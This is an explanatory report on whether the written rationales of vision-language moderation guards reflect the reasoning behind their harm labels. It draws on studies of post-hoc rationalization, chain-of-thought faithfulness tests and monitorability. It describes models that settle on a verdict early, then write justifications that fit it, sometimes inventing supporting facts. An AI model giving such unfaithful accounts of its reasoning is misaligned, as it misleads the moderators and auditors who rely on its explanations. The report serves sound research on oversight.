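# Whether a model's written explanation of why content is harmful reflects the reasoning behind its label

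## What a moderation model writes and what would make its explanation faithful

Content moderation means checking posts, images and messages against rules about what people may publish or what an AI system may produce. People cannot check every item by hand, so platforms and AI companies give part of the work to machine-learning models. Some of these are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. A VLM that labels content as harmful or harmless under a policy is called a safety guard, and its final decision is the label. Many guards now also write an explanation to justify the label. Research papers often call this explanation a rationale.

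A guard's explanation may not reflect why it chose its label, although a moderator who reviews a removed post, or an auditor who checks the guard's decisions, will tend to read it that way. A guard can choose the right label and still misdescribe the picture or identify the wrong thing as harmful. The explanation may also have played no part in the decision.

### What goes in and what comes out

*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a guard as a model that receives an image with its accompanying text and returns an explanation and a binary prediction, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign.

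Guards built for deployment take more kinds of input. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built at NVIDIA that accepts a user's text and, optionally, an image, an AI assistant's reply, and a policy in plain language. The operator chooses between two modes. In direct mode, intended for fast filtering, the guard returns a label and, on request, a list of the categories that the content violates. In reasoning mode, intended for audits and policy review, it first writes a short passage that applies the policy to the content. Reasoning mode did not uniformly improve F1, a score that combines the share of harmful content a guard catches with the share of the content it flags that is actually harmful. The explanation's value therefore lies largely in what a person can learn by reading it.

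The same picture can break one policy and comply with another. *LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) sets out a default policy of nine categories, each listing what content should not contain and what it can contain. Under weapons, for example, the policy bars images of illegal weapons that promote violence and permits weapons in a legal and safe context. An operator can also declare a whole category non-violating, and the guard should then rate as safe an image it should previously have rated unsafe. A good explanation therefore has to connect what is in the picture to the rule in force.

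Moderation models began writing explanations fairly recently. As late as 2025, *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues) described existing VLM guards as trained to output only classifications, and gave the lack of justification as a reason to build a different kind.

### Explanation first or label first

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the input and everything the model has already written. The order of label and explanation therefore matters. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) studied text-only models and named the two orders "explain-then-predict" and "predict-then-explain". In predict-then-explain, the explanation cannot influence the label, provided the model picks the most likely token at each step and never revises earlier tokens. It is a post-hoc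 explanation, meaning that it justifies a label the model has already chosen.

LlavaGuard outputs a safety rating, a category and then a rationale, so the label comes before the explanation. Its training data was produced in the same order. People chose the rating and category for each image. For images under the default policy, Helff and colleagues then gave a VLM the rating and category and had it write the rationale. LlavaGuard thus learned to explain from rationales that a VLM wrote to justify people's decisions.

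GuardReasoner-VL reverses the order, writing its reasoning between one pair of tags and then its result between another. Liu and colleagues call this design "reason-then-moderate". An explanation written first is a chain of thought, text that precedes the label as if the model were working towards it. An ordinary prompt can produce the same order. The baseline prompt of Wang and colleagues tells the model to describe the image, explain step by step why the meme is or is not harmful, and then give a verdict on the last line. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier "Explain-then-Detect" systems for hateful memes were less accurate than models that learned only the labels from examples.

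Some guards mix the two. *SingGuard* (SingGuard Team, 2026) describes a guard built at Ant Group whose slower mode first outputs one word, "safe" or "unsafe", then checks the content against the policy rule by rule, and finally gives a reviewed answer. The team recognized that the reasoning after the first word "may simply rationalize that token" instead of checking the policy afresh, and adjusted the training to reduce this tendency.

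When a model writes its explanation before its label, the explanation can affect the label but is not guaranteed to, because the label may in effect be fixed before the model writes the first word.

### Hateful Memes and the skunk

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from memes, often those in the dataset introduced by *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020). Kiela, Firooz and colleagues built this set of 10,000 memes at Facebook AI to test whether models can combine a picture with its caption. They defined hate speech as an attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Trained annotators took memes from public social media groups, rebuilt them with licensed stock photographs, and rated each for hatefulness.

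For the hateful memes, the annotators then looked for a benign confounder, which Kiela and colleagues define as "a minimum replacement image or replacement text that flips the label" to non-hateful. A model that relies on a word or a face alone will give both versions the same label and get one of them wrong. Confounders make up 40% of the test set, and another 40% consists of memes that are hateful only when the picture and caption are combined. Trained annotators reached 84.7% accuracy on this balanced set, where guessing scores 50%. The best model in the 2020 paper reached about 69%, and a text-only model about 63%. Models have changed a great deal since then, but researchers still use the dataset, including Kern and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Hate*.

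Kiela and colleagues preferred not to feature real hate speech in their opening figure, so they made up milder memes. One shows a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today". The photograph and the caption are each harmless, but together they insult the reader. Replacing the skunk with roses turns the meme into a compliment. Keeping the skunk but changing the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell" turns it into a remark about animals.

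The skunk meme is not in the dataset, and Kiela and colleagues call it "mean" rather than hateful because it doesn't attack anyone for a protected characteristic. Wang and colleagues' prompt uses a broader standard, under which a meme is harmful if it could distress an individual, for instance through mockery. By that standard, the correct label for the skunk meme is "harmful", though barely, and both of its confounders are harmless.

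### Five properties of an explanation

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader, so plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text. A moderator who can see the meme may be harder to convince than one who sees only the explanation.

An explanation is *grounded* if its claims about the image and text are true. Ye and Durrett call this factuality and give an example of an explanation that lacks it. Asked how many chapters a manga series has, a model explained that the series has 64 and answered 64. The passage it was given said that series has 24 chapters and another has 64.

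An explanation is *correct in its harm attribution* if it identifies what makes the content harmful: the target, the type of harm, or the meme's stance towards its subject. Wang and colleagues separate this from grounding because a guard can describe a picture accurately and still misjudge what is wrong with it. They call it mis-attribution when a guard correctly labels content as harmful but its explanation gives a different target, type or stance from the one human annotators recorded.

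An explanation *entails the label* if the label follows from what the explanation states. Ye and Durrett call this consistency. When asked which of two men was older, one of their models correctly wrote that one was born in 1835 and the other in 1808, but then named the man born in 1835.

An explanation is *faithful* if the reasons it states are the ones that produced the label. Papers use the word differently. Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between an explanation and the image, which this report calls grounding. A higher score for their kind of faithfulness gives no information about how the guard reached its label.

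The four explanations below are invented. Each accompanies the correct label, "harmful", for the skunk meme, and each fails a different property.

| Invented explanation | What fails |
|---|---|
| The picture shows a split rubbish bag. Beside it, "love the way you smell today" tells the reader that they stink, which is mockery. | Grounding. The picture shows a skunk. |
| The picture shows a skunk. The caption is an unwanted sexual remark about the reader's body, which is harassment. | Harm attribution. The caption is a sarcastic insult, and nothing in the meme is sexual. |
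| The picture shows a skunk, so the caption teases the reader for smelling bad. Teasing this mild would distress nobody. | Entailment. These reasons lead to the label "harmless". |
| The picture shows a skunk, an animal with a foul smell. The caption only pretends to pay a compliment, so the meme mocks the reader. | Faithfulness. This guard labels every picture of a skunk "harmful", whatever the caption. |

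Anyone with the meme and the policy can find the fault in the first three explanations. The fourth has no visible fault. A careful person would write the same thing, and it fails only because it doesn't match how the guard reached its label. Suppose the guard saw skunks in training only in insulting memes and came to treat the animal itself as a sign of harm. The caption would then have played no part in the label, although the explanation depends on it. The same guard would also label "skunks have a very particular smell" as harmful.

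Plausibility has no separate row because it varies with the reader. The rubbish-bag explanation would satisfy a moderator who could not see the picture. If the skunk-hating guard had instead written that the presence of a skunk was enough to decide the label, the explanation would have been faithful but unpersuasive.

### Why a reader cannot judge faithfulness

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations predates VLM guards. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew it for language-processing systems in general and complained that researchers often measured plausibility but believed they had measured faithfulness. They thought this confusion was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the model's reasoning. A plausible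 but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because the judge acts on reasons the model never used.

They also argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness. To judge whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning, a person would have to know that reasoning already, and would then not need the explanation. Without that knowledge, people can rate only how convincing the text is. Comparison with a reference answer written by people has a similar problem, since it rewards a model for giving the reasons a person would have given. A guard that gets a label wrong also had reasons, presumably bad ones, and a faithful explanation would report them. Some builders of reference data now acknowledge this limit. *EviSafe* (2026), a benchmark with annotated evidence for each safety decision, describes that evidence as observable cues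 in the input rather than "model-internal reasoning".

Checking whether explanations help people do their jobs doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they make better decisions even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

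The argument is convincing against judging faithfulness by reading, but it does not rule out experiments that people design. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves discuss tests that delete the words an explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, applies the same principle in medicine, comparing an explanation's content with how the model behaves when the matching input is removed or restored. A reader can also reasonably grow suspicious when the stated reasons point to "harmless" and the label is "harmful", as in the third invented explanation. Either something unstated moved the label or the guard drew a conclusion that does not follow from its reasons. But when an explanation reads well, the reader cannot tell from the text whether it is faithful.

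Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any readable explanation simplifies what happened inside the model, so there will always be some input on which the two diverge. They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which task and on which kinds of input. For example, a guard's explanations might track its decisions well on photographs of weapons but badly on sarcastic memes.

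### Grounded but unfaithful, faithful but ungrounded

An explanation can be accurate about the picture without being faithful to the guard's decision, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose the photograph in the skunk meme is blurred and the guard misidentifies the skunk as a rubbish bag. It combines the bag with the caption, interprets the meme as mocking the reader, and labels it harmful. The first explanation in the table is then false about the picture but faithful to the decision. It is also useful, because an engineer can learn from it that the fault lies in the guard's image recognition. In the fourth explanation, every statement about the meme is true, but the real cause of the label is missing. A test of grounding alone would reject the first explanation and pass the fourth.

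Published analyses can treat a justification as a record of the model's reasoning without testing whether it is one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) read the justifications that four VLMs wrote for 500 items from Hateful Memes. In one case, LLaVA-7B correctly labelled a misogynistic meme as hateful but justified the label with a phrase that does not occur in the meme. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the model followed an incorrect pathway and worked from fabricated evidence. The invented phrase shows that the justification is ungrounded, but it shows how the model reached its label only if the justification is faithful, which nobody had tested. Their prompt also asks for the classification before the justification, so the model may have made up the phrase after it had output the label.

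## Whether the label is settled before the explanation is written

A guard that explains first turns one input into two outputs. Let x stand for the input, r for the explanation (the reasoning) and y for the label. The probability that the guard writes a given explanation and then a given label is

P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

When a guard writes its explanation r before its label y, the probability of both given the input x is P(r | x) × P(y | x, r). The first factor is the probability of the explanation given the input, and the second is the probability of the label given both the input and the explanation. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes reasoning guards this way, but the equation holds for any guard that writes in this order, however it works inside. The input appears in both factors because the guard can still read the meme when it writes the label.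 If P(y | x, r) is the same for every r, the explanation has no effect on the label.

Two hypothetical guards could both label the skunk meme "harmful" and explain that the caption mocks the reader. The first bases its label on the animal alone, while the second outputs whichever label its explanation supports. Because their outputs on this meme are identical, telling them apart would require giving each guard an explanation it did not write, such as that the caption is a sincere compliment, and then checking the label. The first guard would still output "harmful", but the second would change its label.

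### Explanations written to fit a known label

The way developers train reasoning guards gives some reason to suspect that the label is settled before the explanation is written. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a text-only guard that reasons before it labels. The source datasets had labels but no reasoning, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write it. They gave GPT-4o the user's prompt, the AI's reply and the correct labels, and asked for small steps consistent with the conclusion. GPT-4o therefore did not have to judge whether the content was harmful before explaining the label. The resulting dataset had about 127,000 examples containing 460,000 steps.

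Liu and colleagues trained the guard on this material in two stages. They first trained it to produce GPT-4o's reasoning followed by the correct labels. Then they had the guard answer each example several times and kept the examples it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. On these, they trained it to prefer right outputs, including the reasoning, over wrong ones. They judged outputs only by their labels, so poor reasoning that ended in the correct labels counted as a good example.

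GuardReasoner-VL, the successor for images, uses the same method. GPT-4o receives the true labels, with instructions to keep its result consistent with them and the further instruction "Do not include ground truth in the response." The corpus holds about 13,000 images, some of them from Hateful Memes, and 46,000 image-text pairs. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, the guard writes its own outputs and receives a score for each, based only on format, labels and length, not on the content of the reasoning. The score is (s − 1) / l², where s is the share of the guard's labels that are correct and l is the length of the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. (A version meant to reason more briefly caps l at one sixth.) If both labels are right, the score is 0 at any length. If one is wrong, reasoning of length 0.25 scores −8 and reasoning of length 0.5 scores −2, so the penalty for a wrong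 label is smaller when the guard writes more.

*OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for text, images, video and audio that also learns from critiques written by teacher models. The teachers received each item's label and violated categories, then wrote a critique to justify them. OmniGuard itself outputs its judgement first and its critique last, so the critique comes after the label in both training and use.

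Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) object in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* that this practice teaches a guard to support a predetermined decision. In their text-only alternative, a model sees the prompt without its label and writes the strongest case that the prompt is safe, the strongest case that it is unsafe, and a comparison of the two. But during training, the known label determines which case the guard must name as the winner, and an additional training term pushes the comparison to favour that case.

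A trained guard's explanations may still affect its labels, even if the explanations it was trained on were written with the label already known. Students can learn a method from a textbook solution whose author knew the answer before writing it out. The guard isn't given the correct label when it runs. During training, the easiest way to predict the label is often to infer it from the end of the reasoning, which should make the label depend on the text.

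But the label can depend on the explanation's conclusion without depending on its reasons. A guard might recognize the likely verdict from the image, write reasons that lead up to it, and then copy the verdict from its own last sentence. Replacing the explanation would change the label, even though the stated reasons did not produce the original one. Training a guard on arguments for known verdicts could easily lead to this behavior.

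### Taking the explanation away

Na tested what a guard loses if it stops explaining. Na trained models on two versions of GuardReasoner's own corpus, one with the reasoning followed by the labels and one with the labels alone. The base model, data, optimizer and schedule stayed the same, and Na ran every setting with three random seeds. Na scored the models by their average F1 across detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals. Liu and colleagues had run a similar comparison on their own guard, with very different results.

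| Comparison | Base model | Labels only | Reasoning, then labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na | Llama-3.2-1B | 81.42 | 81.35 |
| Na | T5-base | 80.02 | 72.97 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 74.71 | 81.01 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 72.74 | 81.94 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.48 | 83.34 |

On the 1B model, the two studies report similar results for the guard that reasons but different results for the label-only guard. In Liu and colleagues' results, the label-only guard gets worse as the model grows, and at 8B it scores 56.57 at recognizing refusals. The same 8B model scored 87.65 on that task when they trained it, also without reasoning, on just one of the source datasets. A larger model with more data should not be so much worse at recognizing refusals. More likely, something went wrong in mixing the datasets or their labels, and the reasoning guard is being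 compared with a weak baseline. Na's comparison is therefore more credible for small text guards.

Na gives less weight to the T5 result, because that kind of model can go wrong for other reasons when it has to generate long text. Na also trained LeanGuard, a much smaller model with 395 million parameters, which reads the whole input once and outputs only labels. It scored 82.90, against 82.05 for the released 1B GuardReasoner. This result shows that a small classifier is good enough on these test sets. The comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two models also differ in architecture and pretraining.

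A guard may rely on its explanation even if it labels content just as accurately without one. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On LogiQA, a set of logic problems, writing a chain of thought raised accuracy by only one percentage point. Yet cutting the chain short changed the model's answers more on LogiQA than on six of the other seven sets, so the chain was still influencing its answers.

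Na also offers a theoretical argument. The guard generates its reasoning from the input, so once the input is known, the reasoning carries no further information about the correct label. Formally, I(Y; R | X) = 0, where Y is the correct label, R is the reasoning and X is the input. This follows from the data-processing inequality, which says that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The reasoning could still help the guard compute the label, just as writing out the steps of a long division helps pupils get the right answer, even though the steps contain no information beyond the two numbers. Na accepts this point, calling the argument "almost definitional" and saying that it concerns information and not computation, so the case against the reasoning has to rest on measurements.

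### Writing the explanation again

One of those measurements is resampling, in which the reasoning guard writes new chains for the same input. The chains can differ because a language model usually picks each token partly at random. Na found that resampling changed the majority verdict on 5.08% of inputs, and concludes from this that the guard has in effect decided before it reasons.

The conclusion assumes that the guard forms an initial verdict from the input alone and then writes reasoning to fit it. If the final verdict matches the initial one at least 95% of the time, the reasoning can correct a mistaken initial verdict on at most 5% of inputs. The arithmetic is sound, but resampling doesn't measure how often the two verdicts match. It compares verdicts that follow different chains of reasoning with each other, not with the verdict the guard would have given without any reasoning. If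 a guard's initial verdict were always wrong and its reasoning always corrected it, the final verdict would never change under resampling, even though it was right only because of the reasoning.

We would also expect a stable verdict from a guard that reasons well. A competent moderator who thought through the skunk meme on five different days would vary the wording but should reach the same conclusion. Both of the invented guards from the start of this section would get a perfect score on the test.

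A month later, Na (2026) repeated the test on images in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, resampling the reasoning chains of the 3B version of GuardReasoner-VL five times per input. Two chains for the same input led to different verdicts in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Chain length was almost uncorrelated with whether the verdict was correct (−0.03).

Na also found that once GuardReasoner-VL has written its chain, 99.8% of its verdict scores are at zero or one, so the verdict is almost always fixed by then. When two runs on the same image end in different verdicts, the cause is therefore unlikely to be a random choice at the last word. The image is the same, so the difference must come from what the guard wrote in between. This makes the 7.8% better read as a minimum. The chain made a difference in roughly that share of image comparisons, and the test can't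 show whether it did in the rest.

Na also found that GuardReasoner-VL directs about 6% of its attention to the image when it gives its verdict, compared with 47% if attention were spread evenly over the input. (Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step.) Na takes this as a sign that the model barely uses the image at that point, but warns that attention is not proof of use. The figure could also support the view that the verdict depends on the written explanation. A model that processed the image while writing its description, and then based its verdict on that description, would also give the image little attention at the end.

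Images are also where the reasoning guard, GuardReasoner-VL, keeps an advantage. Na compared it with ResponseGuard, a 2B vision-language guard that outputs only a label. ResponseGuard was slightly better at judging AI replies (F1 of 77.31 against 76.56) and about 150 times faster. GuardReasoner-VL was better at judging what users send (78.71 against 75.91), mostly because of images. On a set of harmful and harmless pictures, it scored 70.93 against 65.52. Na suspects the cause is the image encoder, which neither design trains, but did not test this. The two guards have different base models and training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning chain the way the Llama experiment did for text. The only image comparison on a shared base is still the one in GuardReasoner-VL's own paper, and it favours reasoning.

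### Reading the label early

Researchers can also look for signs of a decision in a model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each token. One way is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that state. In the text study, Na trained a probe on the guard's state just before the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the chain. The probe's confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 both near the beginning of the chain and at the end. Na concludes that the verdict is fixed before the guard writes the chain.

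A flat line at 0.67 is weak support for this, because a probe that gave 0.67 on every input, including harmless ones, would produce the same line. The early reading would need to separate the inputs that the guard later labels harmful from those it does not.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured that separation for a different decision, whether to refuse or comply with a request. They studied four open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. A probe on the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen refusal above a randomly chosen compliance, so 0.5 is guessing. A control given only the word itself stayed near guessing, so the signal was in the internal state and not in the choice of first word. The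 signal appeared quite suddenly, at the end of the prompt.

Even an accurate early probe may detect something other than a decision. A model may represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without having used it to choose a label. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, identify another source of confusion. Just before a model writes a word, its hidden state must contain whatever it needs to write that word. A probe may pick up this information and appear to have found the final answer.

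They tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers, probing at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate and before it had named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe for the next candidate to appear was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the model's final answer was right 22.1% of the time, little better than the 18.6% expected by chance. But in Qwen3-8B, on general-knowledge questions and with a different probe, the final answer was much easier to read than the next candidate. Each probe result therefore needs this control, particularly Na's, because Na trained the probe on the guard's state just before it writes its verdict. The probe may have learned in part to detect that the word "harmful" is coming, and a guard's reasoning about a bad request is full of such words.

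*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out another problem with probe readings taken later in the chain. By then the model's own text is part of its input, so a probe may find a conclusion in the hidden state simply because that text already contains it.

Experiments that change a model's internal activity provide better evidence. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call a software tool from its internal activity before it had generated its reasoning. When they pushed that activity towards the opposite decision, the model's behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports the same pattern for question answering,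 including cases in which the model made up facts to support its new answer.

These experiments show that a model can settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. They don't show how often a guard does this with a meme. The rate ranged from 7% to 79% across tasks, so a rate measured on one task may not hold for another.

### Cutting the explanation short or corrupting it

The most informative tests hold x fixed and change the chain, r. Lanham and colleagues set out the main versions in 2023. In the first, they cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer after one sentence is the same as the answer after six, the last five made no difference. In the second, they had another model insert a mistake into one sentence, let the original model continue from there, and checked whether the answer changed.

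They also replaced the whole chain with dots to see whether the extra computing time alone was helping, and reworded it to see whether the phrasing carried hidden information. The dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording made little difference.

The effect of cutting the chain depended on the task. The full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its chain when it cannot do the task without one. If that holds for moderation, a guard's label should depend on its explanation for a meme whose meaning takes some working out, but not for an obvious photograph of a weapon.

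When researchers insert a mistake into a model's chain of thought, the model writes the rest of the chain and may correct the mistake. An unchanged answer can therefore mean that the model reasoned well, rather than that its answer didn't depend on the text.

Ri and colleagues applied the cutting test to refusals. They took eight chains of thought per prompt, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and had the model respond eight times from each point. Even at the 20% cut, the eight responses from the same cut chain nearly always agreed. This agreement shows that the model's decision is settled at that point, but doesn't by itself show that the model would decide the same way after thinking to the end.

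A second experiment addresses that question more directly and includes the comparison missing from Na's resampling test. Ri and colleagues ran the same prompts with thinking off and with thinking on, 32 times each. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or benign. Where thinking changed the outcome, no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones, so thinking mostly made a model stricter or more lenient with both kinds of request.

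They also looked for passages where a model seems to change its mind, turning from reasons to refuse to reasons to comply or the reverse. They had the model respond 100 times from just before each turn and 100 times from just after it. About 74% of these turns came when at least 95% of the responses already fell on one side. A reader would see the model weighing both sides even though its decision was, in practice, already made.

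Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, corrupted a model's reasoning on judgements much closer to a guard model's. Qwen 3-4B had to decide whether playlist requests to a music assistant broke a policy on harm or hate. Li and colleagues inserted a flawed step halfway through its reasoning and tracked an internal signal associated with unsafe content. The disturbance to that signal faded quickly in cases they call easy and lasted several more steps in hard ones. But they had defined hard cases as those in which corrupting the reasoning made the model's decisions worse, so the decisions in those cases depended on the reasoning by definition. The new finding is that the model's internal state shifted too. The study is also small, with one model and fewer than 1,200 artificial requests.

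For VLMs, researchers have mostly run these tests on exam-style questions. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL models became steadily more accurate on visual mathematics as they used more of the chain of thought. On school science questions, accuracy was high from the start and hardly changed. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, trained a small detector to stop a VLM once its answer was ready. On two general tests, stopping early removed 79.1% and 74.5% of the reasoning tokens, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

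The rise in accuracy shows that the chain affected the answers, because a chain with no influence could not have made them worse. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes how reasoning can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A VLM made to answer early gets the question right, but when it reasons to the end, it misreads a chart or invents a detail and answers incorrectly.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, found a similar dependence on text in VLMs whose reasoning chains mix words with visual material, such as pieces of the image. Changing the words altered the answers considerably, but changing the visual parts had almost no effect. If moderation guards behave the same way, a false sentence about a meme could affect the label more than the meme itself. Nobody has yet settled this by cutting or corrupting the reasoning chain of a guard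 such as GuardReasoner-VL. The published evidence on that model comes from resampling and attention.

A guard's explanation might still be faithful even if the guard failed every one of these tests. Lanham and colleagues note that reasoning written after a decision is not necessarily unfaithful, and that reasoning that does influence the answer may still misdescribe how it does so. If the guard that bases its label on the skunk gave the skunk as its reason, the explanation would be faithful, even though truncating the chain of thought would show that the text had no influence on the label. Finding out whether the text names the real cause requires changing the picture or the caption.

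## Correct labels backed by wrong facts or wrong reasons

Researchers can test an explanation's grounding and harm attribution without knowing how the guard reached its label. Wang and colleagues tested both for five Qwen VLMs with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used their plain baseline prompt and eight more elaborate methods, but didn't test every method on every model. The explanations often misdescribed the picture or attributed the harm to the wrong thing, even when the label was correct.

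### Four sets of memes

The memes come from four datasets. Each dataset has a harmful-or-harmless label for every meme and a second annotation that Wang and colleagues used as the reference for harm attribution.

In *MOMENTA*, Pramanick, Sharma and colleagues (2021) presented two of the datasets, Harm-C on COVID-19 and Harm-P on US politics. They collected real memes from Google Images, Reddit, Facebook and Instagram. Annotators rated each meme harmless, partially harmful or very harmful, and Wang and colleagues merged the last two ratings. For harmful memes, the annotators also recorded whether the target was an individual, an organization, a community or society as a whole.

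*SemEval-2022 Task 5* (Fersini, Gasparini and colleagues, 2022) describes MAMI, a dataset for a competition on detecting misogyny in memes. Its annotators chose among four types of misogyny: shaming, stereotype, objectification and violence. A meme can belong to several types. For example, a meme in which the speaker demands a sandwich from a woman and warns her not to make them ask twice counts as stereotype, objectification and violence.

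The fourth dataset, PrideMM, consists of images about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement. In *MemeCLIP*, Shah, Shiwakoti and colleagues (2024) had annotators record whether each image was hateful, whom the hateful ones targeted, whether the image was meant to be funny, and its stance towards the movement (support, oppose or neutral). Wang and colleagues used the stance labels as their reference.

The table gives the annotators' agreement as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

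| Dataset | Subject | Memes | Reference for the harm | Kappa for the label | Kappa for the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C | COVID-19 | 3,544 | Type of target | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Harm-P | US politics | 3,552 | Type of target | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| MAMI | Misogyny | 11,000 | Type of misogyny | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| PrideMM | LGBTQ+ Pride | 5,063 | Stance | 0.74 | 0.75 |

On Harm-C and Harm-P, annotators agreed more about a meme's target than about whether it was harmful. On MAMI, annotators often disagreed about the type of misogyny, so a guard that differs from the reference on the type may still have given a reason some annotators would have accepted.

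### Checking an explanation fact by fact

To test grounding, Wang and colleagues adapted a method that Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, developed for VLMs' answers about photographs. A language model first splits the explanation into short clauses and marks each as descriptive or analytical. "The caption mocks the reader" is analytical, so the test ignores it. The language model then breaks each descriptive clause into atomic facts, which are statements that make a single claim, such as that an object is present or has a certain colour. Finally, a VLM called the verifier looks at the meme and answers yes or no to each fact. The Visual Evidence Score (VES) is the share of facts that get a yes:

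VES(r, I) = [s(e₁, I) + s(e₂, I) + … + s(eₙ, I)] / n

Here r is the explanation, I is the image, and e₁ to eₙ are the atomic facts. s is 1 if the verifier labels the fact as supported by the image and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues average the result over a dataset and report it out of 100.

Suppose a guard's explanation of the skunk meme makes five claims: the meme shows a skunk, the skunk is black and white, there is a flower, the flower is red, and the caption reads "love the way you smell today". If the flower is actually yellow, four of the five claims are correct and the VES is 80. The VES would also be 80 if the explanation got the flower right but misquoted the caption, although the caption matters far more to whether the meme is an insult.

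With the plain prompt, average scores ranged from 69.1 (Qwen2.5-VL-32B on Harm-C) to 85.5 (Qwen3-32B-VL on MAMI). By the verifier's count, between a seventh and nearly a third of the visual claims in a typical explanation had no support in the image.

Some of those claims were true. One explanation identified a character in a still from the comedy *Red Dwarf* and correctly named the actor who plays him, Chris Barrie. Wang and colleagues list this as a hallucination because the image carries no credits, but people often use such background knowledge to explain memes. The same explanation also mistook a checked bonnet for a Santa hat and got the time of the post wrong, though neither mistake affects whether the post is harmful.

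Jing and colleagues note that another limit of their score is that it penalizes false statements but not omissions. A guard that wrote only "there is a skunk" would score 100. They also found that scores fell as answers mentioned more objects. InstructBLIP, for example, scored 0.895 on answers that mentioned one object and 0.662 on answers that mentioned ten. A method can therefore lower its VES just by making the guard describe more objects.

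The verifier makes mistakes too. Jing and colleagues' scores had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings, compared with 0.20 for the best older measure. Their most accurate verifier agreed with people on 85% of facts. That check used ordinary photographs and answers from two early VLMs. Wang and colleagues used newer, probably better models for every step, but they don't report comparing VES with human judgement on memes. Their verifier, Qwen3-VL-32B, is also from the same family as the guards and may misread memes in the same ways. In one of their published examples, the image was too blurred for them to read the captions, so they accepted the verifier's answer.

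If a verifier wrongly rejected 15% of true facts, an explanation with no false claims would score about 85, so the absolute scores are uncertain. If the explanations are similarly detailed, comparisons between methods are more credible because the same verifier judged all of them.

### Better labels with worse descriptions

On Harm-C, a method called U-CoT+ made all five VLMs label memes more accurately but describe them less accurately.

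| VLM | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, U-CoT+ | VES, plain prompt | VES, U-CoT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.4 | 72.0 | 73.3 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 60.5 | 72.6 | 69.1 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-VL | 65.0 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-32B-VL | 65.0 | 71.5 | 75.6 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63.6 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 51.4 |

These guards are not very accurate. In the Harm-C test set, 230 of the 354 memes are harmless, so a guard that always answered "harmless" would be 65.0% accurate. Only one of the five VLMs beats that with the plain prompt, and only slightly, but all five do with U-CoT+.

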